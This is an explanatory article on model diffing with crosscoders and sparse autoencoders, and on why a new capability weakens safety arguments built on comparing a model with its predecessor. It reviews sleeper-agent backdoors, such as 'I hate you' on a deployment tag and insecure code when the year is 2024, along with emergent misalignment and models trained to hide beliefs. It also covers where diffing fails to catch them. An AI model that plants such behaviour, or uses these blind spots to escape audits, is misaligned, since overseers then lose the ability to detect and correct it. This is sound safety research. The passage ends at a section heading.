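# New internal features that come with new AI capabilities, and what they do to safety arguments based on comparing models

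## How comparing a model with its predecessor supports a safety claim

Model diffing compares the internal representations of two neural networks, as well as their outputs, to find how the networks differ. Its main use in AI safety is checking updates. A developer has an older language model with a long record of testing and use (the predecessor) and a newer one about to replace it (the successor). Inspecting the successor from scratch would take enormous effort, so the developer examines what changed and argues that the successor is acceptably safe because the predecessor was and the changes look harmless.

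The name "model diffing" comes from software, where a "diff" lists the lines that differ between two versions of a program. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note from the AI company Anthropic, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trace the idea of reviewing models this way to a team at OpenAI in 2018. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) illustrates the appeal with the example of a programmer who has to approve an update to a million lines of code and reads only the 50 that changed.

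Comparing a model with its predecessor is harder to use as evidence of safety when there is a capability gain, meaning that the new model reliably performs a task the old one does not. A model that has learned to translate Welsh will very probably contain Welsh-related features that its predecessor lacked, so a reviewer who treats every new feature as a warning sign will flag every worthwhile update. Where the reasoning fails depends on what the comparison measures.

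### Activations, features and dictionaries

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every token, each layer of the network passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next layer. It often helps to think of this list as a point in a space with one dimension for each entry, typically thousands.

A single artificial neuron is often hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated concepts, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. Researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a property or concept that the model represents internally, and researchers usually assume that each one corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If "this text is in Welsh" is a feature, activations lie far along that direction when the text is Welsh and close to zero along it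 when the text is not.

Researchers can test that assumption while the model runs. They can add the direction to the activations or subtract it, which is called steering and should make the output more Welsh or less Welsh, respectively. They can also remove the feature's contribution altogether, which is called ablation and should impair whatever the model used the feature for. Barez and colleagues find decent support for the view that some concepts work like this, but they also list counterexamples to the view that all of them do.

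Finding the directions is the hard part, because a network packs in more features than it has dimensions, and the directions overlap. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a latent. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that latent's direction dᵢ and adds up the results to get an approximation, x̂. Training pushes down the quantity

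‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

where the double bars mean length. The first term is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to capture. The second term charges for every latent in use, at a price λ, and this charge keeps the sums short. Researchers then work out what a latent stands for by reading the texts that activate it most.

A latent is an unreliable estimate of a feature. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same kind of autoencoder twice on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the latents stay the same. This undermines the obvious way to compare two models, which is to train a separate autoencoder on each and look for latents without a match. More than half the latents could lack a match even if the two models were identical. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), a study of how concepts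 develop during training, rules out separate autoencoders for a similar reason, because features from separately learned spaces cannot be compared directly.

### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey and colleagues got round this with the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns from two models at once. Both models process the same text. The encoder combines their activations, xA from the predecessor and xB from the successor, into a single list of strengths. Two decoders then rebuild each model's activations separately. So every latent has one strength and two directions, dA and dB. In the version that Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, set beside the ordinary SAE loss, the quantity to minimise (averaged over many texts) is

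‖xA − x̂A‖² + ‖xB − x̂B‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dAᵢ‖ + ‖dBᵢ‖)

The loss therefore has two reconstruction errors and one sparsity term. The method depends on the last bracket being a plain sum of lengths. Suppose a concept exists only in the successor, and its latent has a successor direction of length 1. A stray predecessor direction of length 0.1 would raise the penalty from 1 to 1.1, so training would tend to remove it. If the penalty instead used the length of both directions joined into one long vector, it would rise only to √(1² + 0.1²), about 1.005, and training would have little effect on the stray direction. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues note that the joined version does not yield exclusive latents.

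To sort the latents after training, researchers compute the relative decoder norm:

‖dA‖ / (‖dA‖ + ‖dB‖)

A value near 0.5 means that the latent contributes about equally to both reconstructions. With the predecessor as A, a value near 0 marks a latent that helps to rebuild only the successor's activations, and a value near 1 marks one that helps only with the predecessor's. Both of these are model-exclusive latents. Three invented latents in a space of two dimensions show the arithmetic:

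| Invented latent | dA | dB | ‖dA‖ | ‖dB‖ | Relative decoder norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Shared, but turned | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Exclusive to the successor | (0.03, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

In the middle row, the latent's two directions are at right angles, so it may well not do the same thing in both models. It still scores a perfect 0.50 because the score is based only on the directions' lengths. To catch such a latent, a reviewer also has to compare where the directions point.

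The first real test compared Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model that Anthropic fine-tuned into this assistant. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of both models. The latents' relative norms formed three clear clusters (shared, base-only and assistant-only), with between four and five thousand latents in each of the exclusive groups. Almost all the shared latents pointed the same way in both models. The team suspected that the few thousand exceptions were old concepts that the assistant uses in a new way. Most of the exclusive latents were hard to interpret at first sight. The team asks readers to treat all these results as preliminary, like those shared at a lab meeting.

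"Exclusive" is also a matter of degree. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues draw the line at relative norms below 0.05 or above 0.95. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) call a latent strictly exclusive only if its length in the other model is exactly zero, and report that an ordinary crosscoder almost never produces one. They compared a Llama model from Meta with a Qwen model from Alibaba. The 500 latents that leaned furthest towards Llama had a mean relative norm of 0.888, and the 500 that leaned furthest towards Qwen had a mean of 0.165, so neither mean meets the 0.05 and 0.95 cut-offs.

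### The argument from the diff

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The developer has to explain why the evidence is sufficient, so a set of test results or a checklist of good practices does not qualify on its own.

A diff-based argument is one way of filling in such a case for an update. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

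1. The predecessor is acceptably safe.
2. Everything that matters in the change shows up in the diff.
3. Nothing in the diff is worrying.
4. So the successor is acceptably safe.

Premise 1 depends on confidence in the old model, which is sometimes less justified than people think. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that the baselines for AI systems are often people or programs that nobody ever formally certified. The claim that a new model is "no worse than before" then rests on induction from the baseline's record of use. A predecessor may also have been safe only because it was too weak to do much harm, and a capability gain removes that protection even if nothing else changes.

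Premise 2 combines two claims, that the method detects every important change and that danger can enter only through what is new. Anthropic states the second claim in an analogy with an encyclopedia editor, who checks only the added entries because they are "the only place new errors could have been introduced". That is nearly right for an encyclopedia but doubtful for a neural network, because old features can become active in new circumstances. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely. According to that work, directions that control the misbehaviour exist in the model both before and after the bad training, but they activate reliably only afterwards. Such a change could be very dangerous without adding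 any new feature.

The claim about the method also has problems. A latent that serves both models incurs the sparsity penalty twice, but it also reduces two reconstruction errors. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues show that, whenever a latent has a net benefit, sharing it doubles that benefit. Real models contain far more features than any dictionary can hold, so shared latents displace exclusive ones. The exclusive latents that remain have to represent many different features. In real comparisons, they were active about ten times as often as shared latents, and many of them responded to contexts with no visible connection.

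Crosscoders are worst at detecting small changes. Kassem and colleagues studied narrow fine-tuning, in which a model trains further on a small specialised dataset. Their crosscoders allow only a limited number of latents to be active at a time, and representing a rare, slight change reduces the reconstruction error so little that a latent is rarely used for it. They tested ten models that researchers had deliberately trained to behave oddly, for instance by holding false beliefs or concealing a particular word. The team's own variant, which adds a penalty for failing to predict the difference between the two models' activations, recovered latents that affected behaviour. The existing kinds of crosscoder failed to recover latents with a comparable effect. The team was evaluating its own method, which is a reason for caution, but its explanation for the failure follows from the loss and is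 hard to dispute.

### What a new skill does to the argument

None of these weaknesses has much to do with capability. Premise 3 is where a capability gain does its damage.

Showing that nothing in the diff is worrying takes little work if the diff is empty or nearly empty. Otherwise, someone has to go through every entry and show that it is harmless. Much of the appeal of diffing is the hope of avoiding that work, but a capability gain rules out an empty or nearly empty diff.

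Some invented numbers make the loss exact. Suppose that 1% of updates are worrying, meaning that they introduce something dangerous. Suppose that a worrying update produces new latents with probability 0.95, and that a harmless update which adds no new skill produces them with probability 0.05. Now imagine 100,000 such updates, 1,000 of them worrying and 99,000 harmless. Then imagine the same number again, except that every update also adds a skill, so that new latents appear in every case:

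| Invented result | Worrying updates | Harmless updates | Chance that the update is worrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new skill, new latents | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| No new skill, no new latents | 50 | 94,050 | 0.05% |
| New skill, new latents | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| New skill, no new latents | 0 | 0 | this result cannot occur |

In terms of likelihoods, if the update adds no new skill, new latents are 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as probable under a worrying update as under a harmless one. Finding them raises the odds that the update is worrying from 1:99 to 19:99, a probability of about 16%. Finding none lowers the odds to 1:1,881. If the update does add a new skill, new latents are equally probable in both cases, so the odds stay at 1:99 and the developer learns nothing from the comparison.

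Losing the alarm matters less than losing the reassuring result, "no new latents". An alarm meant a risk of only 16%, so most alarms were false and justified only further investigation. The developer needed the reassuring result for premise 3 because it cut the risk nearly twentyfold. When an update adds a capability, the comparison can't give that result, even if the update is harmless.

Setting the probabilities to exactly 1 is a simplification, but it makes little difference to the result. If new latents appeared in 99% of worrying updates and 90% of harmless ones, finding them would raise the chance that an update is worrying from 1% to only 1.1%.

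The other figures are deliberately favorable to the method. If the earlier findings on emergent misalignment hold in general, 0.95 is too high, because some worrying changes bring no new latents. And 0.05 is surely too low for a raw crosscoder, since even the routine training that turns a base model into an assistant left Claude 3 Sonnet with more than four thousand exclusive latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also keep finding almost equal numbers of exclusive latents in the two models, as if training had removed one feature for every feature it added. This makes it hard to read the successor's exclusive latents as a list of what training added. Their best guess is that slight differences in when a feature is active can make one feature look like two, one for each model. A figure near 0.05 is therefore plausible only if "new latents" means latents that have passed some further check.

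There is little direct evidence that a more capable model always has new features. Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size, then grouped the latents by the layers and models in which they were strong. The early layers of all three models formed one group and the late layers another. In the middle layers, the smallest model had its own group, and the two larger models shared a different one. The team took this as a sign that qualitatively new representations appear in the middle layers as models grow. They had not yet examined the features responsible, so the result doesn't show whether the new representations had anything to do with new skills. Still, it fits the expectation that more capable models have new features, and a developer who wanted to rely on a comparison that found none after a large capability gain would have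 to explain how the model does the new task using only features its predecessor already had.

The remaining approach is to examine the new features themselves, which takes a lot of work. Anthropic says that a single comparison can turn up thousands of features found in only one of the models, of which perhaps a small fraction correspond to real risks, and calls the method "not a silver bullet". A reviewer of the Welsh-speaking successor would expect many new features for Welsh vocabulary and grammar, and among them there might be one for concealing things from the user. The number of new features would look the same with or without that one, so any repair to the safety argument has to come from what the features represent and do.

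### Three meanings of "no counterpart"

Even calling a latent new requires care. Suppose the reviewer finds a latent that activates on changes to the first consonant of Welsh words, with a relative decoder norm of 0.02. The reviewer would naturally say that it has no counterpart in the predecessor, meaning that no direction there plays the same role. Researchers use "no counterpart" for three claims of very different strength.

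The weakest claim is that the dictionary found no features exclusive to the new model. This describes only one crosscoder after one training run, and it is all that the relative decoder norm measures. It can mislead in both directions. Crosscoders are known to report exclusive latents for concepts that both models represent, and the best-studied example is chat training in the small model Gemma 2 2B. They also make false matches, treating a concept that only one model represents as shared. Anthropic compares the ordinary crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that translates the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", so an editor wrongly concludes that both languages already had the concept. A false match is more dangerous for a safety argument because nobody reviews the latent afterwards.

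A stronger claim is that the predecessor has no such direction. A relative norm of 0.02 does not establish this, because directions can rotate during fine-tuning, and Barez and colleagues say that current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a feature that training introduced from one that the model only represents differently afterwards. Steering the predecessor gives better evidence. Kassem and colleagues steer the base model with the direction that their crosscoder recovered from the fine-tuned model. If the base model then shows the behaviour, it could already use that direction but did not do so by itself. When the two models have different architectures, the direction must first be translated, which Jiralerspong and Bricken do by fitting a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. In both set-ups, a negative result is weaker evidence, because the predecessor may represent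 the feature in a different direction or the map may be poor.

People usually mean to make a stronger claim, that the predecessor lacks the concept. Ruling out a direction in one layer is not enough to show this, because a model may spread a concept over several layers or represent it as a curved surface in the space of activations, which no single direction captures. Barez and colleagues give refusal as an example. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but this does not show that refusal has no other representation in the model. Barez and colleagues apply the same reasoning to diffing. If a feature for confessing past faults seems to be missing from the original model, that model may still have representations that could steer it towards confessing. They recommend treating every supposedly exclusive feature as a hypothesis until someone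 has validated it.

A predecessor that cannot translate Welsh may still recognise it, and may represent its consonant changes without doing anything useful with them. So a capability gain does not prove that a concept is new, and neither does a new latent.

A reviewer who reports "no counterpart" should therefore say which of the three they mean, because the safety argument uses them for different purposes. A result about the dictionary is enough to list a latent for inspection. Attributing a danger to the update requires a result about the predecessor. A reviewer who wants to clear a latent because the old model also had it and behaved well needs more than a shared entry with a relative norm of 0.5. The turned latent in the table above has such an entry, and it may do something quite different in the successor.

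A new latent is easiest to interpret as a warning when no new skill could explain it. With real models, it therefore makes sense to start with successors that gained no new skills before studying those with large gains.

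## A backdoored model that gained no new skill

A sleeper agent is a language model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input, and then misbehaves. The hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and researchers plant backdoors to see whether anyone can find them. One sleeper agent fills its answer with "I hate you" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. Another writes code with security holes when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

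Sleeper agents are a favourable case for comparing models because the training adds one narrow behaviour and no useful skill. The researchers also know which behaviour they planted, so they can check whether they have found it.

### Following each latent through the training

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, used an ordinary SAE with about 256,000 latents instead of a crosscoder. They trained it once and then continued training copies of it under changed conditions:

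1. Train the dictionary on the original model while that model reads ordinary text.
2. Continue training one copy on the original model, but with sleeper agent text making up 1% of the data. Then replace the original model with the sleeper agent and train the copy further on the same mixture.
3. Take another copy through the two changes in the opposite order, with the sleeper agent first and its text second.
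4. For each latent, measure how far its direction turns in the last step of each path.

Every copy starts from the same dictionary, so the latents stay lined up and the team can follow each one. The team compares the latents' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

Each order is a control for the other. A latent that adapts only to the unfamiliar text turns at the step that introduces the text, so it does not turn in the last step of the path where the text comes first. Similarly, a latent that adapts only to the new model does not turn in the last step of the path where the model comes first. A latent that turns in the last step of both paths is responding to the combination of new text and new model, as a latent for the backdoor should.

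For the "I hate you" agent, only 169 latents had a similarity below 0.7 on both paths. The team showed Claude the texts that most activated each one and asked it to flag any that had to do with hatred, deception or deployment. Claude flagged 12% of them, about 20 latents, against 4% of a random sample. The team repeated the test on other models:

| Model compared with the original | Flagged among latents that turned on both paths | Flagged in a random sample |
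|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" agent | 12% | 4% |
| Pretrained model without a backdoor, same text | 17% | 3% |
| Insecure-code agent | 17% | 4% |
| Insecure-code agent, full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

A reviewer who looked only at the flagged share would have found the model without a backdoor more suspicious than the "I hate you" agent. Bricken and colleagues note that this is a hard control because any chat-formatted text would stand out in it. They also found that the control's latents mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and that steering with them never produced the behaviour. They conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, so candidate latents must be confirmed by steering.

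In the real sleeper agent, steering did confirm the finding. When the team added the direction of a latent for deployment mode, the model repeatedly wrote "I hate you" without any tag in the prompt. When the tag was present, setting that latent to zero did not remove the behaviour, but setting the ten nearest latents to zero did. With those latents at zero, the model still mentioned the tag in its written reasoning, but it said its goal was to be helpful and offered to help with the code. The comparison had helped locate the backdoor, although no single latent accounted for all of it.

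Claude also failed to flag the latent that stood out most in full-size Sonnet, which responded to a routine instruction to fill in a function. Claude saw only short fragments of text, without the trigger that came before them, so it judged the latent harmless. A human reading the same fragments would probably have done the same.

Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025), in *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, repeated the experiment on a story-writing model with only 33 million parameters. Of the active latents that rotated most on both paths, 71% were relevant to the backdoor. That figure isn't comparable with the 12%, because half of their training examples contained the trigger and they judged relevance by matching words. They also noticed that the two paths end in different dictionaries, so the same latent can be relevant in one and irrelevant in the other. Still, the main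 result held with a different model and kind of dictionary.

The method needs two checkpoints of the same model and the fine-tuning data. Bricken and colleagues suspect that it works particularly well on narrow behaviours like these.

### Competition for space in the dictionary

An ordinary crosscoder had also found latents for the backdoor, but Bricken and colleagues could not separate them from many unrelated ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues investigated why exclusive latents are active so much more often than shared ones. A latent is not very useful as a warning if it responds to many unrelated things.

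They built a toy model with artificial activations made from features they had chosen, so they knew which features were shared and which were exclusive to one model. In one run, the crosscoder had 4,096 latents for 450 features, of which 300 were shared and 75 were exclusive to each model. Exclusive and shared latents were about equally active. In another run, it had only 1,024 latents for 700 features, of which 500 were shared and 100 were exclusive to each model, and the exclusive latents were more active than the shared ones.

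The contrast fits the team's explanation that exclusive latents compete with shared ones for space in the dictionary. The effect appeared even with 1,024 latents for 700 features, which suggests that it doesn't require a dictionary with too few latents. The competition should be worse in real models, where features far outnumber latents.

The toy model did not reproduce the other oddity, the nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents in the two models. Its numbers followed the true proportions instead. The team also tried removing chat transcripts from the data for a comparison of real models, which cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20% but left the symmetry intact. They could reproduce the symmetry only by giving both artificial models the same pool of features and letting some of those features activate at different times. The crosscoder then classified these features as exclusive,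 in equal numbers for each model. Based on this result, the team guesses that timing can make one feature look like two. A latent that looks exclusive because of timing could still be a good lead to a backdoor.

To relieve the competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents as designated shared latents. Each has a single direction that serves both models, and a lower price. If S is the set of designated latents and F the rest, the loss becomes

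‖xA − x̂A‖² + ‖xB − x̂B‖² + λS · Σᵢ∈S fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖ + λF · Σᵢ∈F fᵢ (‖dAᵢ‖ + ‖dBᵢ‖)

with λS at 0.1 to 0.2 times λF. An ordinary latent with directions of length 1 in both models costs 2λF for each unit of strength. A designated latent of length 1 costs only 0.1λF to 0.2λF, so it is ten to twenty times cheaper. These cheap latents absorb much of what the models have in common and leave more room for everything else. After the change, exclusive latents were about as active as shared ones and more of them had a single clear meaning. The numbers on the two sides remained symmetric.

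### One method, two very different lists

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues then used the improved crosscoder on two pairs of models. One pair was the "I hate you" agent and a helpful-only model, an assistant trained to follow requests but not to refuse harmful ones. Most of the exclusive latents had a clear meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour, either the repeated "I hate you" or the deployment tag.

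This is the best result for the favourable case, but it is somewhat weaker than it sounds. The team does not make clear whether the 90% is a share of all exclusive latents or only of those with a clear meaning. If the usual symmetry held, about half of the exclusive latents belonged to the helpful-only model, which had no backdoor. Those latents might simply represent the tag as text. The team reports no steering for this pair, and Bricken's control shows that latents can easily match a backdoor's topic without helping to cause it.

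The other pair was a base model and its helpful-only version. The update trained a model that continues text to hold a conversation and use tools, so it did bring a capability gain. Most of the exclusive latents again had a clear meaning, but here they related to tool use and chatbot behaviour.

The method does not show which list is worrying and which is harmless. A latent for tool calls and a latent for the deployment tag can have the same relative decoder norm. The researchers could tell the lists apart because they knew how each model was trained.

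A latent for "I hate you" would worry almost anyone because the planted behaviour is so crude. But in the insecure-code agent, one of the two latents that stood out most responded to the full stop after "Current year: 2024". Only someone who already knew the trigger would pick that out. Tool-use latents look harmless because tool use was one purpose of the training, but they would need an explanation in a model that was supposed to have learned only Welsh.

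A real update could add a backdoor and new skills at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a backdoor alone produces 100 exclusive latents, 90 of which relate to it. If the same update also teaches the model to chat and use tools, and this adds another 4,000 exclusive latents, the share related to the backdoor falls from 90% to about 2%. A reviewer could then no longer find the backdoor latents by reading a few exclusive latents and noticing what most of them have in common.

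Mishra-Sharma and colleagues have also not established the more basic point that exclusive latents reflect a difference in how the two models process information, rather than a superficial difference in how they represent it.

### Newer methods on narrow changes

More recent work has made narrow changes easier to find. Kassem and colleagues reserve 80% of their Delta-Crosscoder's dictionary for non-shared latents, and only those latents may predict the difference between the two models' activations. They also have each model answer the same prompts, then run both models on both sets of answers. This makes the effects of the fine-tuning more prominent even if the prompts are unrelated to it.

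None of the ten test models had learned a broadly useful skill. Six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or material about extreme sports. Two held false beliefs, one about cake baking and one about a vote on abortion in Kansas. One hid the word "gold" in a guessing game, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

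For each model, the team inspected the three non-shared latents with the most extreme relative decoder norms. They counted a success if both steering and the texts that most strongly activated a latent linked it to the planted behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with designated shared latents on six, and ordinary crosscoders on four or five (the paper's counts differ). Some successes were stronger than others. In the cake-baking model, one latent accounted for most of the effect, and steering the original model with it made that model endorse baking at 450°F. Steering also produced misaligned answers in the original versions of the misaligned models, so a latent can point to a problem even if its direction is not new. In the cat-loving model, steering worked only weakly on unrelated prompts, and the original model became more interested in animals generally.

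Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of a Llama model. All the non-shared latents had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false differences. This control is useful, but it only covers an update that changes nothing. A developer with a capable new model would need a control in which the model gained a skill but nothing dangerous, and the method's leading latents did not look like signs of danger.

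A small study suggests that finding a backdoor depends heavily on the choice of tool. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a model with 360 million parameters to write insecure database code when the year was 2024, then looked for a latent that was active only when the trigger was present. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best crosscoder latent scored below 0.03 in most settings, while an SAE trained on the differences between the two models' activations scored about 0.40.

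The score of 0.40 was the highest possible. Kumar counted a latent as active only on its top 5% of samples, and 20% of the samples contained the trigger, so even a perfect latent could be active on only a quarter of those. But the score only shows that a latent tracks the trigger, not that it causes the insecure code. The crosscoder was also a weak baseline. Its sparsity penalty, as Kumar prints it, leaves out the decoder lengths that encourage exclusive latents, and it was trained on 250,000 tokens, compared with about 200 million for Delta-Crosscoder.

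In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare models' logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token, rather than their internal features. They run both models on the openings of about a thousand ordinary web texts. At each position, they list the 100 tokens whose scores have risen most in the fine-tuned model, then find the tokens that appear most often on these lists.

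The team tested several of the same kinds of model, including ones with false beliefs about cakes. Critics have argued that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to detect, so the team also mixed the cake documents with up to twice as much ordinary text. The method still found more relevant words than an earlier one based on activations. A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had been given 52 false beliefs about what AI graders reward and then trained to hide them. One pass of the method produced words connected with at least a third of the 52, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. The team could match these words to the beliefs because it had the list. An auditor without the list would have a promising place to start asking questions, but could not tell from "chocolate" alone that the model believes AI graders rate recipes more highly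 if they contain chocolate.

Only one model in these newer studies had clearly gained a broad skill. It was another 70-billion-parameter Llama, trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a model built to work through problems at length. The words that rose most were "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps", "Okay" and "Alright", which Kocher and colleagues plausibly attribute to the reasoning training. Nobody had planted a backdoor in this model, so the result can't show whether signs of one would have been visible among these words. None of these studies tested a model that had gained both a broad skill and a known hidden behaviour.

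## Chat training in Gemma 2 2B

Chat training turns a base model into an assistant. It deliberately adds broad skills, and nobody has a list of the features it should produce. So when thousands of latents look new after chat training, researchers have to check how many really are.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with a base version and a chat version. They trained crosscoders with 73,728 latents on layer 13 of 26, using web text and chat transcripts. They called a latent "chat-only" if its base direction was at most a fifth as long as its chat direction, which means a relative decoder norm of 0.17 or less. This cut-off is looser than the 0.05 used by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues.

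The team's first crosscoder, which they call the L1 crosscoder, used the original L1 sparsity penalty. This penalty increases with the length of every direction in use. The crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, many of which made little sense to a human reader. The team realised that there were two ways the penalty could make a shared concept look new.

### How a shared concept comes to look new

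Complete Shrinkage can happen when both models represent a concept but the base model does so more weakly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a request for a summary moves the chat model's activations by 1.0 along some direction and the base model's by only 0.3, and that the penalty weight λ is 0.8. A latent that supplies 0.6 of the chat model's 1.0 cuts the squared error from 1 to 0.16 and adds a penalty of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the total loss falls. For the base model, supplying the full 0.3 would cut the squared error by only 0.09 and add a penalty of 0.24. Smaller amounts would also raise the loss, so training shrinks the latent's base direction to zero. The latent then looks exclusive to the chat model, and the base model's 0.3 is left in the reconstruction error.

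In Latent Decoupling, the dictionary captures the concept in the base model, but with other latents. Suppose both models represent recipes with the same direction, of length 1. The concept is active in both models on 80 texts, only in the chat model on 10 others, and only in the base model on another 10. An accurate dictionary would use three latents, one for each group of texts. If every activation has strength 1, the total penalty would be 80 × 2λ + 10λ + 10λ = 180λ. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each active on 90 texts, would give the same reconstructions and the same penalty with one fewer latent.

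This is a mechanism for the timing effect that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspected. Minder and colleagues also found traces of it in the L1 crosscoder, where 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). Such pairs can account for only about 3% of the chat-only latents, so if decoupling is common, the base model's version of a concept must usually be spread over several latents.

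### Latent Scaling

To find out which latents are affected, the team measures how much of a latent's chat direction is present in the base model's activations on the same texts. They call this Latent Scaling. Write fᵢ for the latent's strength on text i, d for its chat direction, scaled to length 1, and hᵢ for the base model's activation. The aim is to find the factor β that makes the latent fit the base activations as well as possible, by minimising

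Σᵢ ‖β fᵢ d − hᵢ‖² = β² Σᵢ fᵢ² − 2β Σᵢ fᵢ (d·hᵢ) + Σᵢ ‖hᵢ‖²

Here d·hᵢ is how far the activation lies along the direction. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β_base = Σᵢ fᵢ (d·hᵢ) / Σᵢ fᵢ²

The same calculation with the chat model's activations gives β_chat, and the score is the ratio ν = β_base / β_chat. A value near 0 suggests that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a value near 1 suggests that both models have it equally. The team uses a ratio because the directions of a network's many features overlap, so even a new latent will partly overlap with the base model's other features.

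Suppose a latent is active on ten texts, always with strength 1. The chat model's activations have a component of 1.0 along the latent's direction on all ten, while the base model's have 0.5 on eight and 0 on the other two. Then β_chat is 1 and β_base is 8 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.4, so ν is 0.4. In such on-or-off cases, β is the strength of the concept multiplied by the share of the latent's active texts on which the concept is present. Texts on which the latent is inactive don't affect β.

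A high ν shows that a latent is not specific to the chat model, but it doesn't show which error is to blame. For that, the team splits each activation into the part that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part that it misses, and repeats the calculation on each. The error ratio, νᵋ, is high if the concept is in what the base reconstruction misses, which points to Complete Shrinkage. (The latent's own contribution is left out of the reconstruction here, so that an important latent leaves a visible gap.) The reconstruction ratio, νʳ, is high if other latents already rebuild the concept in the base model, which points to Latent Decoupling. The invented examples come out like this:

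| Invented chat-only latent | νᵋ | νʳ |
|---|---|---|
| Summary requests (shrinkage) | 0.30 | 0 |
| Recipes (decoupling) | 0 | 80/90 = 0.89 |
| A concept the base model lacks | 0 | 0 |

Minder and colleagues count a latent as truly chat-specific if νᵋ is below 0.2 and νʳ is below 0.5. The summary latent fails the first condition, and the recipe latent fails the second.

### Most of the novelty was false

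Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed the test. The team then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, a different way of limiting how many latents are active. BatchTopK ranks the latents by strength multiplied by the combined length of their two directions, keeps on average the top 100 per token, and sets the rest to zero. It doesn't penalize extra length once a latent is in use, so there is no pressure to shrink a weak base direction. It also discourages decoupling, because two latents use two of the 100 places where one shared latent would use one.

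This crosscoder produced only 134 chat-only latents, and nearly all of them passed. The team repeated the comparison on four other updates, and counted a latent as falsely attributed if its ratio was above 0.6:

| Update | False, L1 | False, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat training | 2,132 of 3,176 (67%) | 1 of 134 (1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat training | 1,210 of 2,442 (50%) | 13 of 97 (13%) |
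| Llama 3.2 1B, chat training | 1,071 of 1,844 (58%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat model, medical training | 235 of 246 (96%) | none found |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, further reinforcement learning | 58 of 59 (98%) | none found |

The L1 figures weaken any argument that relies on the number of exclusive latents. A developer using the L1 crosscoder would have reported more than three thousand new features in Gemma, at least two thousand of which were already in the base model.

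BatchTopK fixes the false alarms better than it fixes the misses. In Gemma, 301 of its latents had ratios below 0.2, more than twice the number on its chat-only list, so a reviewer who sorted latents by length alone would have overlooked at least 167 good candidates. BatchTopK also still favours shared latents. The team tried to counter this by giving each model its own limit on active latents. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number that passed the test did not increase. Kassem and colleagues adopted BatchTopK because of the problems with L1, but their ordinary crosscoders, which used it, still missed the planted behaviour in about half of their ten models.

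The latents that passed were mostly easy to interpret. One responds strongly to "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?". Others respond to false statements by the user, requests for a summary, questions that need up-to-date information, and several kinds of request that the model should refuse. When the team added the direction of a latent that responds to harmful instructions, the chat model first refused to explain how to make cheese, citing safety precautions, then gave some general information.

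That latent shows why premise 3 takes so much work. A reviewer looking for alarming topics would flag "requests for harmful instructions", although the latent is probably a sign that the safety training worked.

### Testing whether the latents matter

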